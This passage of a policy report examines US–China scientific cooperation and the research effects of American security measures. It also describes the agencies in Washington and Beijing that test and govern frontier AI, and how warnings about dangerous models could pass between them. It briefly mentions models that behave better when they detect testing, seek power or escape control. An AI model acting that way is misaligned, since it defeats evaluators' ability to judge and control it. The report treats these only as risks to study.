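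The agreement was due to expire in August 2023. The governments extended it twice for six months while they negotiated, then let it lapse on 27 August 2024. They signed a renewal in Beijing on 13 December, which runs for five years from the date of the lapse. The United States obtained three main changes:

- The agreement now covers only work between the two governments, and only in the natural sciences. The earlier version also encouraged cooperation between universities and extended to the social sciences.
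- Neither side should arbitrarily detain or threaten the other's scientists, or prevent them from leaving, because of work under the agreement.
- An annex lets government agencies exchange data on equal terms.

The main scientific agreement between the United States and China still covers subjects such as climate, oceans, geology, influenza and air quality (Lan, 2024, *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*). An American official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) cited earthquake sensor readings as an example. The agreement excludes AI, semiconductors and other critical technologies, so it does not cover joint research on AI safety, even though the two countries' presidents have agreed to discuss the subject.

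Little seems to have happened under the new text. In 2025 CSIS described cooperation between the governments as highly constrained. *Shifting tech landscape*, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's May 2026 survey of scientific exchanges, mentions the agreement as a sign of continuing ties. But its examples are a seminar for teachers, student visits and academic forums, and it names no research project that the two governments have started since the renewal. The agreement may still be useful because officials can return to it without negotiating a new one.

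### How large was the effect of the American measures?

Joint papers might have declined after 2018 even without any American investigations. To isolate their effect, economists compare two changes:

effect = change among researchers with US–China ties − change among similar researchers with other foreign ties

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the NIH investigations. Its measure of citations fell for everyone after 2018, because newer papers have had less time to be cited. But it fell by 9 per cent more among scientists who had worked with China, and by about 10 per cent more after adjustment for differences between the groups. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked at grants, and *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025)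 studied researchers in China.

| Study | Researchers with US–China ties | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 American life scientists with co-authors in China | 78,086 with co-authors in other foreign countries | Papers down 2.1%, citations down 10.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 American scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 with other foreign co-authors | US federal funding down 17.5% |
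| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 Chinese researchers who relied on American co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European co-authors | Papers down about 1%, papers in top journals down 9%, citations down 6% |

American scientists with Chinese partners published almost as much as before, but other researchers cited their work less. Fields that depended heavily on NIH money and had many Chinese partners were affected most, which supports the idea that the investigations were responsible. However, life scientists with Chinese partners already had over three times as many citations as the comparison group, so the result depends on how well the adjustments account for differences between the groups.

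The loss of funding could mean that agencies rejected more applications from scientists with Chinese partners, or that these scientists applied less often. Li and colleagues count grants, so they cannot easily separate the two. They find that scientists who changed their research topics avoided most of the loss, but this did not help those in sensitive fields, those of Asian descent or those early in their careers. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of the scientists with Chinese partners had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

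Aghion and colleagues come closest to measuring collaboration itself. The Chinese researchers' work with Americans fell by around 7 per cent relative to the comparison group's work with Europeans, and by 14 per cent in top journals. They became less likely to publish with Americans they had met recently and more likely to publish with those they had known for over five years. The measures therefore seem to have damaged new partnerships more than old ones. New partnerships may matter more in the long run, as older scientists retire.

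These studies cannot attribute the effect to any one policy. The China Initiative and the NIH investigations began within three months of each other, during a trade war. Aghion and colleagues treat all the new restrictions of 2018 as a single shock.

### Rules or fear?

Very few scientists faced an investigation, so most of the effect must have come from the reactions of those who did not. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 per cent worried about working with China and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, most often because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form.

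These percentages are probably too high. Xie and colleagues did not use a random sample, and they warn that frightened scientists were more likely to respond and may have overstated their fears. A broader survey, which Aghion and colleagues cite, covered 1,949 researchers at leading American universities in 2021. Among those who had recently done research involving China, 16 per cent had unexpectedly ended or suspended a collaboration. The most common reason was that they wanted to keep their distance because of the China Initiative.

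Flynn and colleagues find signs of fear even among people whom no policy targeted. They collected the online CVs of 129,223 people who started doctorates between 2008 and 2019. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and many chose other English-speaking countries. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 per cent less productive, judged by their publications. The effects extended to people from third countries and to those without professional ties to China. Enrolment fell further in Republican-leaning states. They also cite research that found no rise in visa refusals that could account for the decline.

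Much of this began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative, when anti-Chinese rhetoric was growing in the American presidential campaign. Jia and colleagues, however, found that the productivity of life scientists fell only after 2018. Both findings could be right, because a student choosing a university can react to a hostile speech within months, while an established professor with a laboratory, grants and half-finished projects may take longer to change course.

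The studies also disagree about researchers in China. Flynn and colleagues find little or no loss of productivity, while Aghion and colleagues find a clear loss of quality. This is probably because Flynn and colleagues studied researchers who had relied on American publications, which they could still read, while Aghion and colleagues studied researchers who had relied on American co-authors, who are harder to replace.

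Chinese-born scientists in the United States had often linked laboratories in the two countries. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) suggests that most of the early drop in joint papers happened because fewer of these scientists worked with colleagues in China, though it calls for more research.

### The pandemic and the growth of Chinese science

China nearly closed its borders from 2020 to the end of 2022, which ended most visits. This must have reduced the number of joint papers, but it cannot explain changes that began before the pandemic. Jia and colleagues find that citations of scientists with Chinese partners were already falling behind in 2019. The comparison groups also help separate the pandemic's effects from other causes, because the border closure kept out Germans as well as Americans. The pandemic could still distort the results if it affected American partnerships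 differently, for example because the American and Chinese governments were accusing each other over the origin of the virus.

The growth of China's own research does not by itself explain why Americans became rarer among the country's foreign co-authors. Aghion and colleagues find that Chinese researchers who lost American co-authors replaced them with less accomplished ones from elsewhere and then published less in the best journals. If Chinese scientists had simply caught up and no longer needed American expertise, they should have done equally well without those partners.

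Growth at home did protect China as a whole, and the number of papers its researchers published in top journals kept rising. Aghion and colleagues estimate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 of these papers in 2021, instead of 60,000, if the lost collaborations had continued. The estimate is rough, but it suggests a large loss.

### The case for the restrictions

China has stolen American technology, sometimes with academic exchange as a cover. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing and then sought details of the company's jet engine fan blades. An American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison in 2022. Another court convicted Hao Zhang, a professor at Tianjin University, of stealing designs for wireless components from two American companies. Zhang had worked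 on Pentagon-funded research as a doctoral student in California. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. The Justice Department has said about 60 per cent of its trade secret cases have some link to China.

Supporters of the restrictions also worry that the Chinese military could benefit from joint research even when nothing is stolen. Timothy Heath, a former China analyst for the US military, told Kharon that Chinese civilian universities work more and more closely with the armed forces. Fudan, for instance, signed a cooperation agreement in July 2025 with a chip company that the US government put on the Entity List two months later. Members of Congress have made accusations about a Stanford professor who also held a post at a research centre belonging to the academy that develops China's nuclear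 weapons. According to Mayer Brown, the professor acknowledged support from the US Department of Energy in about 58 joint papers, 31 of them with that centre. Members of both parties have raised concerns. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* quotes Ro Khanna, a Democrat, who told a House hearing in July 2026 that American research on quantum technology and sensitive AI must not reach the Chinese military.

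However, the documented thefts give limited support to restrictions on open research. Xu, Zhang and Ding all went after companies' secrets, which a ban on joint university papers would not have protected. In the editorial *The China Initiative must end* (2022), Thorp, the editor of the Science journals, found very little evidence that the initiative had uncovered any transfer of trade secrets to China. The Chinese military can also read what American scientists publish. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built a chatbot on an AI model that the American company Meta had released publicly.

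Partners in a joint project mostly gain practical knowledge that they couldn't get from a published paper, such as how to run a difficult machine or which approaches have already failed. This knowledge can be valuable to a weapons laboratory, so it is reasonable to refuse to fund work with such a laboratory. The same concern is a much weaker reason to stop an epidemiologist from working with a civilian hospital.

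Nobody has measured the benefits of the restrictions as carefully as the costs, partly because a transfer that never happened leaves no record. Some effects could also count as either a cost or a benefit, since a security official may welcome the fall in Chinese researchers' publications in top journals that an economist may regret. ASPI treats the decline in joint work on critical technologies as a sign that the policies are working. But the loss per researcher was about as large in the American life sciences as in China, according to Aghion and colleagues, and Chinese science as a whole continued to grow.

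The fear among people with no professional ties to China is the hardest effect to justify, because discouraging them protects no secrets. A published list is better in this respect than the China Initiative, since a scientist can look up an institution and know what the law allows. But the NSF ban applies to everyone a listed institution employs, whatever the research subject. Fudan is on the Section 1286 list, so the ban would stop an American with NSF money from working with Fudan's computer scientists on a test for deceptive AI models, even if both sides planned to publish everything.

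## Which officials answer for technology risk in Washington and Beijing?

No single office in Washington or Beijing is responsible for technology risk. The American government's most experienced testers of AI models work in a small Commerce Department centre that cannot give companies orders. China has several laboratories that test models, but no government agency whose job is to judge the dangers of the most capable ones. The officials who can give companies orders, or speak to the other government, mostly rely on others to tell them what a model can do.

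### The expertise-authority gap

To negotiate about dangerous AI models, a government has to test them, assess threats to national security, weigh the effects on industry, conduct diplomacy and get a decision from its leader. Both governments have people who do each of these jobs, but they work in separate institutions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from June 2026, calls this the expertise-authority gap.

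Presidents can still agree to talk, but Asia Society argues that their agreement then produces "a channel rather than a process". Its main evidence is the Geneva channel of 2024, which had no technical institution behind it and did not continue after the change of president. One case is weak evidence, since a new president can also drop a dialogue that is working, as Trump did with the cyber dialogue in 2017.

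Much of the expertise lies outside both governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the developers the world's foremost experts on their own products. It wants the US government to draw on their expertise in talks with China, while remembering that they have their own interests.

| Function | In Washington | Main limit | In Beijing | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the NSA for hacking ability; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | CAISI can only recommend | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes | No authority over developers |
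| Assessing security threats | NSA and other intelligence agencies; National Cyber Director | Built to study adversaries and networks | Cyberspace regulator; security ministries; the army | Overlapping duties, little contact with foreigners |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department; White House science office | Also promote the industry | Planning, industry and science ministries | Also promote the industry |
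| Diplomacy | Treasury; State Department | Few technical staff | Foreign and commerce ministries | Cannot direct other ministries |
| Final decision | The president, with a new task force | No settled adviser on models | Xi, with the party commissions | Several leaders share the subject |

### Who does what in Washington

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let CAISI evaluate their advanced models, but it cannot delay or forbid a release. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

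The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, gained a role in testing AI models on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that helps to defend civilian infrastructure, 60 days to create a secret process for measuring how well models can hack, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The same three agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order sets up extensive procedures for a voluntary scheme, with the NSA administering the tests.

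The NSA has far more money and political influence than CAISI, and a memorandum of 12 June strengthened its director's role in protecting the government's most sensitive networks, MeriTalk reports. But it is an awkward counterpart for Chinese officials, because its director also commands the American military's hackers and the new tests cover cyberattacks but not biological weapons or models that escape control.

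Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, coordinates cyber policy from the White House. He helped draft the June order and, according to Asia Society, has tried to make his office the lead agency on frontier models. His staff mostly deal with network defence, ransomware and foreign hackers. Government Executive (2026) reports that in June Trump also told Cairncross's office, the FBI and the office of the intelligence director to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. A company that discovers a dangerous capability could now reasonably contact at least five federal bodies.

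The Energy Department has narrower expertise. Since April 2024 its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top secret setting to see whether the models would help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. They and Anthropic also built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, and an industry association is sharing the method with other developers. Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological misuse may be among the easiest subjects for a technical exchange with China, because neither government wants such knowledge to spread. If so, the Energy Department would need to take part in the talks.

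The State Department's arms control bureau deals with deterrence, escalation and new military technology, so it would be the natural choice to lead the military part of an AI dialogue. It is less suited to questions about testing and releasing commercial products. The Treasury leads the talks but has only a small AI staff and depends on other departments for nearly all the technical knowledge.

The Commerce Department does have one binding power, export control. In June it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 over fears that hostile governments or criminals could get around the model's safeguards. It lifted the restriction within three weeks. But this power belongs to the department's export control officials, not to CAISI's testers.

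### Who has left, and who has arrived

CAISI has had three heads since April 2026. The White House forced out the first, Collin Burns, four days after he started because he had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office, took over and resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also been CAISI's acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). A Chinese official who got to know CAISI's director in the spring would have had to build a relationship with a new one twice by August.

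It has also become unclear who CAISI reports to. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, to manage it jointly. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story from The Information. By November CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. CAISI is officially still part of the Commerce Department. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

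Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. For the talks with China, the risk of interference matters more, because Beijing will discount a warning if it thinks political staff influenced it. The evidence that CAISI can still speak freely is mixed. In June officials told it to stop publishing its evaluations of models, and in August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. But it still publishes guidance. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring the extra help that a model gives someone with a task.

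On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of these four members comes from the Treasury or the Commerce Department.

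The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. At its first meeting it commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report will cover cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and control of models. So the group closest to the president has authority but had to ask another body to assess the risks.

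### Who does what in Beijing

China's agencies have more legal power over AI companies than American ones do. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, requires developers of large language models to undergo a security assessment, and public AI services get approval mainly through its registration system. The CAC has its origins in information control, and Zhuang Rongwen, its head since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department.

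The CAC also guided work on version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency centre, CNCERT/CC, published in September 2025. The framework covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it grades risks by severity. It is the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. American negotiators would benefit from referring to it, since Chinese officials can discuss its categories without first having to defend them at home.

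Three ministries treat AI mainly as something to develop. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, directs investment and data centre construction. It has also gained influence over cases where AI firms move their ownership abroad. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, and its vice ministers have represented China at several AI summits.

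The security bodies are harder for outsiders to observe. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, regulates companies' network security and investigates cybercrime, while the Ministry of State Security collects intelligence. Since 2018 the army has kept small teams in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an to look for commercial inventions with military uses. These teams can send assessments of frontier models to the leadership through the army's own channel, without going through any civilian ministry.

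Party commissions sit above the ministries and let senior leaders steer several parts of the state at once. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a position on both the commission that oversees the CAC and the national security commission. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang works through the Central Science and Technology Commission, which coordinates state programmes in AI and chips. Two other vice premiers, He Lifeng and Zhang Guoqing, oversee trade and industry. Asia Society believes Xi has deliberately balanced these portfolios and avoided giving any one leader all of them.

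Beijing is not known to have reorganised any of this since June. The only visible change is the commerce ministry's role in the talks with the United States.

### Why CAISI and CnAISDA do not match

An American official looking for China's version of CAISI would probably find the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its founders presented it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, with the support of Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, two of Tsinghua's best-known scholars. Unlike CAISI, an agency that tests models, CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and does no testing itself, though its name suggests a single body with the same role.

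Several of its members test models or could do so. They include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI in July 2025, and CAICT, a government research academy that works on testing and standards. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the US Entity List since 2025, so American officials might hesitate to exchange technical material with it. The remaining members named by Asia Society are two research institutes and a think tank attached to the industry ministry. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, is another possible partner.

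The mismatch causes practical problems. CAISI can sign an agreement on behalf of a US government agency. If CnAISDA signed one, it is unclear which of its members would have to carry it out, or whether the Chinese government would consider itself involved. CAISI also tests unreleased models alongside the companies' staff. The Chinese institutes have good relations with companies but do not appear to have comparable access, or a way to test models in secret with the police or with specialists in biological weapons. An exchange between the two sides would therefore work best on methods that either can apply to published models.

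CAISI is an uncomfortable partner for China because it evaluates Chinese models as well as American ones, and people in Washington sometimes use its assessments in political arguments. According to Asia Society, US officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers even when both attended the same international meetings. The official talks might lead Beijing to concentrate its testing in a few institutions and give them some authority. Asia Society would welcome this, and it would make the Chinese side easier to contact.

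### The officials whom foreigners meet

Americans who work on AI risk mostly meet Chinese diplomats, trade officials and professors. The foreign ministry lacks the rank to direct the Cyberspace Administration of China, the planning ministry or the army. It also lacks the staff to evaluate an AI model and relies on outside experts, such as those at Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua. The commerce ministry has more leverage because it controls exports, but the planning ministry can take over an AI case that involves national security.

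The scholars are further from decisions. AI Safety in China cautions that their published views "do not reflect official government policy", although they help to shape the debate at home. Several have good access to officials and are useful for passing on ideas, but they can't make promises on the government's behalf.

Cai Qi rarely deals with foreign negotiators on AI. He sees the CAC's work directly through the cyberspace commission, and a threat assessment sent through the commission is likely to reach Xi quickly. The ministry officials who clear AI services and the police who investigate attacks are also largely absent from international meetings. China has reasons to keep them away, since security officials everywhere avoid explaining their work to foreigners. As a result, an American can attend every dialogue for years and never meet anyone who could order a Chinese company to change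 a model.

He Lifeng is a partial exception. He belongs to the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders, and negotiates with Bessent in person. He can probably get a message to Xi, but his portfolio doesn't cover cyberspace, the police or the army, so he would have to persuade colleagues of similar or higher rank to act.

### A warning from Washington

Suppose that CAISI tests a popular Chinese open-weight model, meaning one that its developer has published for anyone to download. Hospitals and companies in both countries use it. With a little prompting, the model finds a previously unknown flaw in common hospital software and writes a program that exploits it. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used it for an attack yet.

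The warning would first have to clear several offices in Washington. CAISI's testers would tell Raman, and probably also Kratsios and Cairncross. The NSA would want to check that the message did not reveal how the government's secret tests measure hacking ability. It might also prefer to keep quiet about the flaw, since its mission is offensive as well as defensive. The Treasury would then have to agree to send the message, and Bessent's staff might worry about its effect on the trade talks. Each office has a respectable reason to delay, and it is unclear whether anyone below the president has the power to overrule them all.

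Next, someone must decide whether the finding is reportable. The incident channel, which seems the obvious route, has no published triggers. Bessent has spoken of each government giving warnings about its own models, but this model is Chinese, and there has been no attack. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the channel was earlier described more broadly, as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. A cautious official could use either version to justify sending the warning or holding it back.

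The channel is not known to have any staff, so Washington would also have to choose a recipient.

| Recipient | What it could do | Where the message might stop |
|---|---|---|
| He Lifeng, through Bessent | Take it to the top leadership | His staff see a move in the trade talks |
| Foreign ministry | Pass on a formal note | It cannot give orders to a regulator |
| CAC | Press the developer to assess and change the model | It waits for approval from the party commission |
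| Ministry of Public Security | Warn companies and look for attackers | It suspects an intelligence operation |
| CNCERT/CC | Alert organisations that run the software | It has no power over the developer |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Repeat the test | It has no power over anyone |
| The developer | Release a safer version | Its lawyers advise against replying to a foreign government |

Even a recipient who took the warning seriously would wonder about the motive. Asia Times reports that Bessent said in July that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones, so a message from his department about a dangerous Chinese model could look like part of the same campaign. Given Chinese objections to risk frameworks that Washington defines alone, officials in Beijing would probably ask for the test itself, but the NSA might allow only a summary.

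It helps in this case that the model is public. If CAISI could share its prompts, the Shanghai laboratory could run them on its own copy and confirm the result, perhaps within a day, without seeing anything secret about the model. Officials in Beijing would give its confirmation more weight than an American's.

Even then, nobody could recall the model, because people who already had the file could keep using it after the developer withdrew it and published a version with stronger safeguards. Repairing the hospital software would help most, and CNCERT/CC and the software's maker matter more for that than the AI developer. Washington's best chance would probably be to send two messages at once, one from Bessent to He Lifeng so that someone in authority expects the problem, and one from CAISI to a Chinese laboratory that can check it. There is no public sign that either government has arranged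 this.

### A warning from Beijing

Suppose the Shanghai AI Laboratory finds that an American model can help attackers find flaws in software used by Chinese banks. Its scientists would need permission to tell anyone abroad. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid sharing details of an unpublished software flaw with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The rules were written for ordinary software, and it is unclear how they apply to an AI model that finds flaws. A careful director would first ask the Cyberspace Administration of China or the industry ministry, and might wait a long time for an answer.

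If Beijing agreed, CAISI would be the sensible place to call. Its staff could understand the report and repeat the test, and they know whom to ask at the big developers. But a Chinese official could not easily tell who was in charge there. The acting director has a whole institute to run, and Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton can all claim some responsibility for the subject.

The alternatives to CAISI are worse places to send the report. Hardly anyone in Beijing would give the NSA a list of weaknesses in Chinese banks. CISA protects American infrastructure, so it would have a reason to act only if American banks used the same software. The State Department could forward a diplomatic note. The Commerce Department could bar foreigners from using the model, as it did with Fable 5, but this would hurt the Chinese companies that rely on it. The Treasury is used to dealing with China's commerce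 ministry, but it would have to send the report to CAISI anyway.

American recipients would also be suspicious. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model properly without access to it, and people in Washington tend to hear this as a request for American technology. An American recipient might therefore not pass on a report that ended by asking for more access to finish the tests.

But if the report did reach the developer, the outcome could be better than in the first case. The most advanced American models mostly run on their developers' own servers, so a company can change one for all its users within hours. No agency has a general power to require such a change, but companies usually want to fix this kind of fault. The Shanghai scientists might get the quickest result by writing directly to the company, if they knew someone there.

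Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group that would oversee several subgroups, so that each side would know whom to contact about each issue. Each subgroup would have lead agencies named in advance and would include technical officials and industry representatives. Existing defence channels would handle military AI. Each government would first have to choose its lead agencies, which in Washington means turning down some of those now competing for the role.

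### Are the offices really the problem?

Others see political will as the real constraint. They argue that leaders create offices when they want them, so the existing agencies mostly reflect what leaders have cared about so far.

Recent events give this view considerable support. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force five days after he and the AI companies' executives announced a voluntary safety accord. Bessent's department had little experience of AI, but it started talks that had been stalled for two years, because both presidents wanted them. CAISI's weakness also comes from political choices. The White House removed CAISI's first director of the year, the administration told it to stop publishing evaluations, and $10 million is a trivial sum for a government that considers AI more important than the internet. In Beijing, the fragmentation is also a political decision if Xi does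 keep the subject divided among several leaders on purpose.

Asia Society accepts that distrust and competition are fundamental. It claims only that weak institutions explain why moments of political will so often produce no results. The incident channel fits this claim, since both presidents approved it in September but it has not yet been set up. But the delay could equally be a sign of weak political will, because presidents can approve something in general and lose interest in the details.

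The two explanations differ more clearly over what an order from the top can achieve quickly. A president can quickly appoint a coordinator or name a lead agency, but building testing skill takes longer because it depends on people who have worked with many models and whom companies trust with unreleased ones. The United States already has such people, but authority over them is scattered, so a decision by Trump could close much of the American gap. China would probably need longer even if Xi acted immediately, since no Chinese tester appears to have the access to unreleased models and secret facilities that CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories have built up since 2024.

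## How does a researcher or a company find a counterpart?

Researchers and companies usually find a counterpart through someone who already knows people on both sides. A few small organisations, mainly Concordia AI in Beijing and the US-based Safe AI Forum, make many of these introductions. There is no public record of a standing safety contact between a leading American AI laboratory and a Chinese one.

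In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, an American security company, discovered that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database of users' chats and secret keys open on the internet. They didn't know whom to contact. They told Wired magazine that they had sent a warning to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. Nobody had replied, but someone closed the database within half an hour of the warning.

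Writing to everyone worked because any engineer can see what is wrong with an open database. It would work much less well for a finding that a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, because few employees could judge the finding and the sender would not want it to circulate.

### Why the right person is hard to identify

Much of the Chinese debate on AI safety takes place in Chinese. Concordia AI publishes English summaries of some of it. In May 2026, for example, its newsletter AI Safety in China summarized the views of scholars from Tsinghua, Fudan and a foreign policy think tank. AI models now translate well, so a foreigner can read almost any Chinese paper. It is harder to know which of thousands of authors to read, and which have any influence.

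Concordia AI also helps by collecting Chinese papers on the safety of frontier models and sorting them by subject. Its slides show growing Chinese interest in testing whether models seek power or can help with chemical or biological weapons, but less work on interpreting what happens inside frontier models. An American who tests for biological misuse therefore has more people in China to write to than one who studies interpretability.

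The usual ways of contacting a stranger also work badly. LinkedIn removed social networking from its Chinese service in 2021 and closed the service in August 2023, and China blocks WhatsApp and Signal. Once researchers find a possible partner, they still have checks to make. Under national guidance, academics are typically asked to consider a foreign partner's military links, and may be asked to compare the partner's name and institution with sanctions lists, according to Bucknall and colleagues. These checks are easier to do on a former colleague than on someone the researcher knows only from a paper.

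### How introductions happen

Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, was previously an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford. Fynn Heide, a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum, also came from the centre. China Focus traces other former members to Google DeepMind, Britain's AI Security Institute and think tanks in Washington. Someone in this network can often reach a Chinese laboratory by emailing an old colleague, who then emails a contact in Beijing.

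Concordia AI also takes Chinese research to American companies. In October 2026 its staff visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical employees on China's approach to AI safety, according to a Politico report relayed by Maxwell (2026) in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of*. They also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia AI's international work, said the Americans mainly asked whether China would slow the development of advanced AI if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

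Part of the answer became public a few weeks later, when Chinese AI experts rejected calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down and argued that innovation should continue alongside safety measures (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). A private briefing can add details that a public statement omits, such as which Chinese researchers disagree.

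People without such contacts can meet counterparts at conferences. Concordia AI ran the safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 and 2025, and its *AI Safety in China* advertised another forum, on frontier models and AI agents, in July 2026. Singapore hosted a conference in April 2025 that led to a joint list of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. China Focus regards Singapore as acceptable to both sides. In March 2026, Safe AI Forum researchers went to Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how different countries regulate frontier AI. Counterparts can also meet at European events, including some of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

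Former employers connect people as well. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Engineers who worked together there don't need an intermediary to find one another. Neither do scientists who have published together, and American AI safety papers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country. But these ties favour people with long careers. After 2018 Chinese researchers kept working with Americans they had known for years and lost newer partners, so a young safety researcher in Hangzhou may need an introduction more than a professor did ten years ago.

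### What if an intermediary closes?

Concordia AI does an unusual number of jobs for a small organisation. It publishes the English newsletter and a yearly report on AI safety in China, tests models, hosts forums and brings delegations to the United States. It also compiled the count of twelve unofficial dialogues between China and the West. This workload can cause delays. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) came out late and covered three months because the staff had been busy with the Paris summit and other projects.

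China Focus argues that the personal network would survive the closure of any single channel. That is probably true of people who already know each other, and if Concordia AI closed, its past reports would stay online. But nobody else would immediately know which engineer at a Chinese company had just taken over model testing, or be able to vouch for a stranger to that engineer. Several of the people who might step in come from the same Oxford centre and depend on the same few private foundations.

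An intermediary could lose trust without closing. Concordia AI is registered in Beijing and needs the Chinese authorities to tolerate its work. Americans would discount its introductions if they came to think it passed on only what Beijing approved, and Chinese officials could stop its trips abroad if they thought it gave American companies useful information about Chinese ones. Nothing public suggests that either has happened. Organisations that want to guard against this could ask for introductions through two routes, such as Concordia AI and a university co-author, and keep their own list of contacts.

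### What Chinese developers have published

An outsider who wants to discuss dangerous capabilities with a company would start with its frontier safety framework, which describes the capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some frameworks also show who is responsible. Anthropic's, for example, creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks. They include South Korea's Naver, Canada's Cohere and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) compares eight developers and lists a framework for each of the five American ones, but none for the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The nearest Chinese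 equivalent is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which came with results from risk tests.

Chinese companies have signed commitments more readily. In December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen others signed domestic AI safety commitments that closely resemble the international ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment. DeepSeek did not join a second round the following year. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, signed the international commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, which include publishing a framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those commitments, although it described compliance elsewhere as patchy too.

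A company that hasn't published a safety framework may still do safety work and keep its rules private. Weak safety practices are also not unique to China. The three companies that failed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) were DeepSeek (Chinese), xAI (American) and Mistral (European). But without a published framework, an outsider cannot tell which team to write to or whether the company considers a particular capability dangerous.

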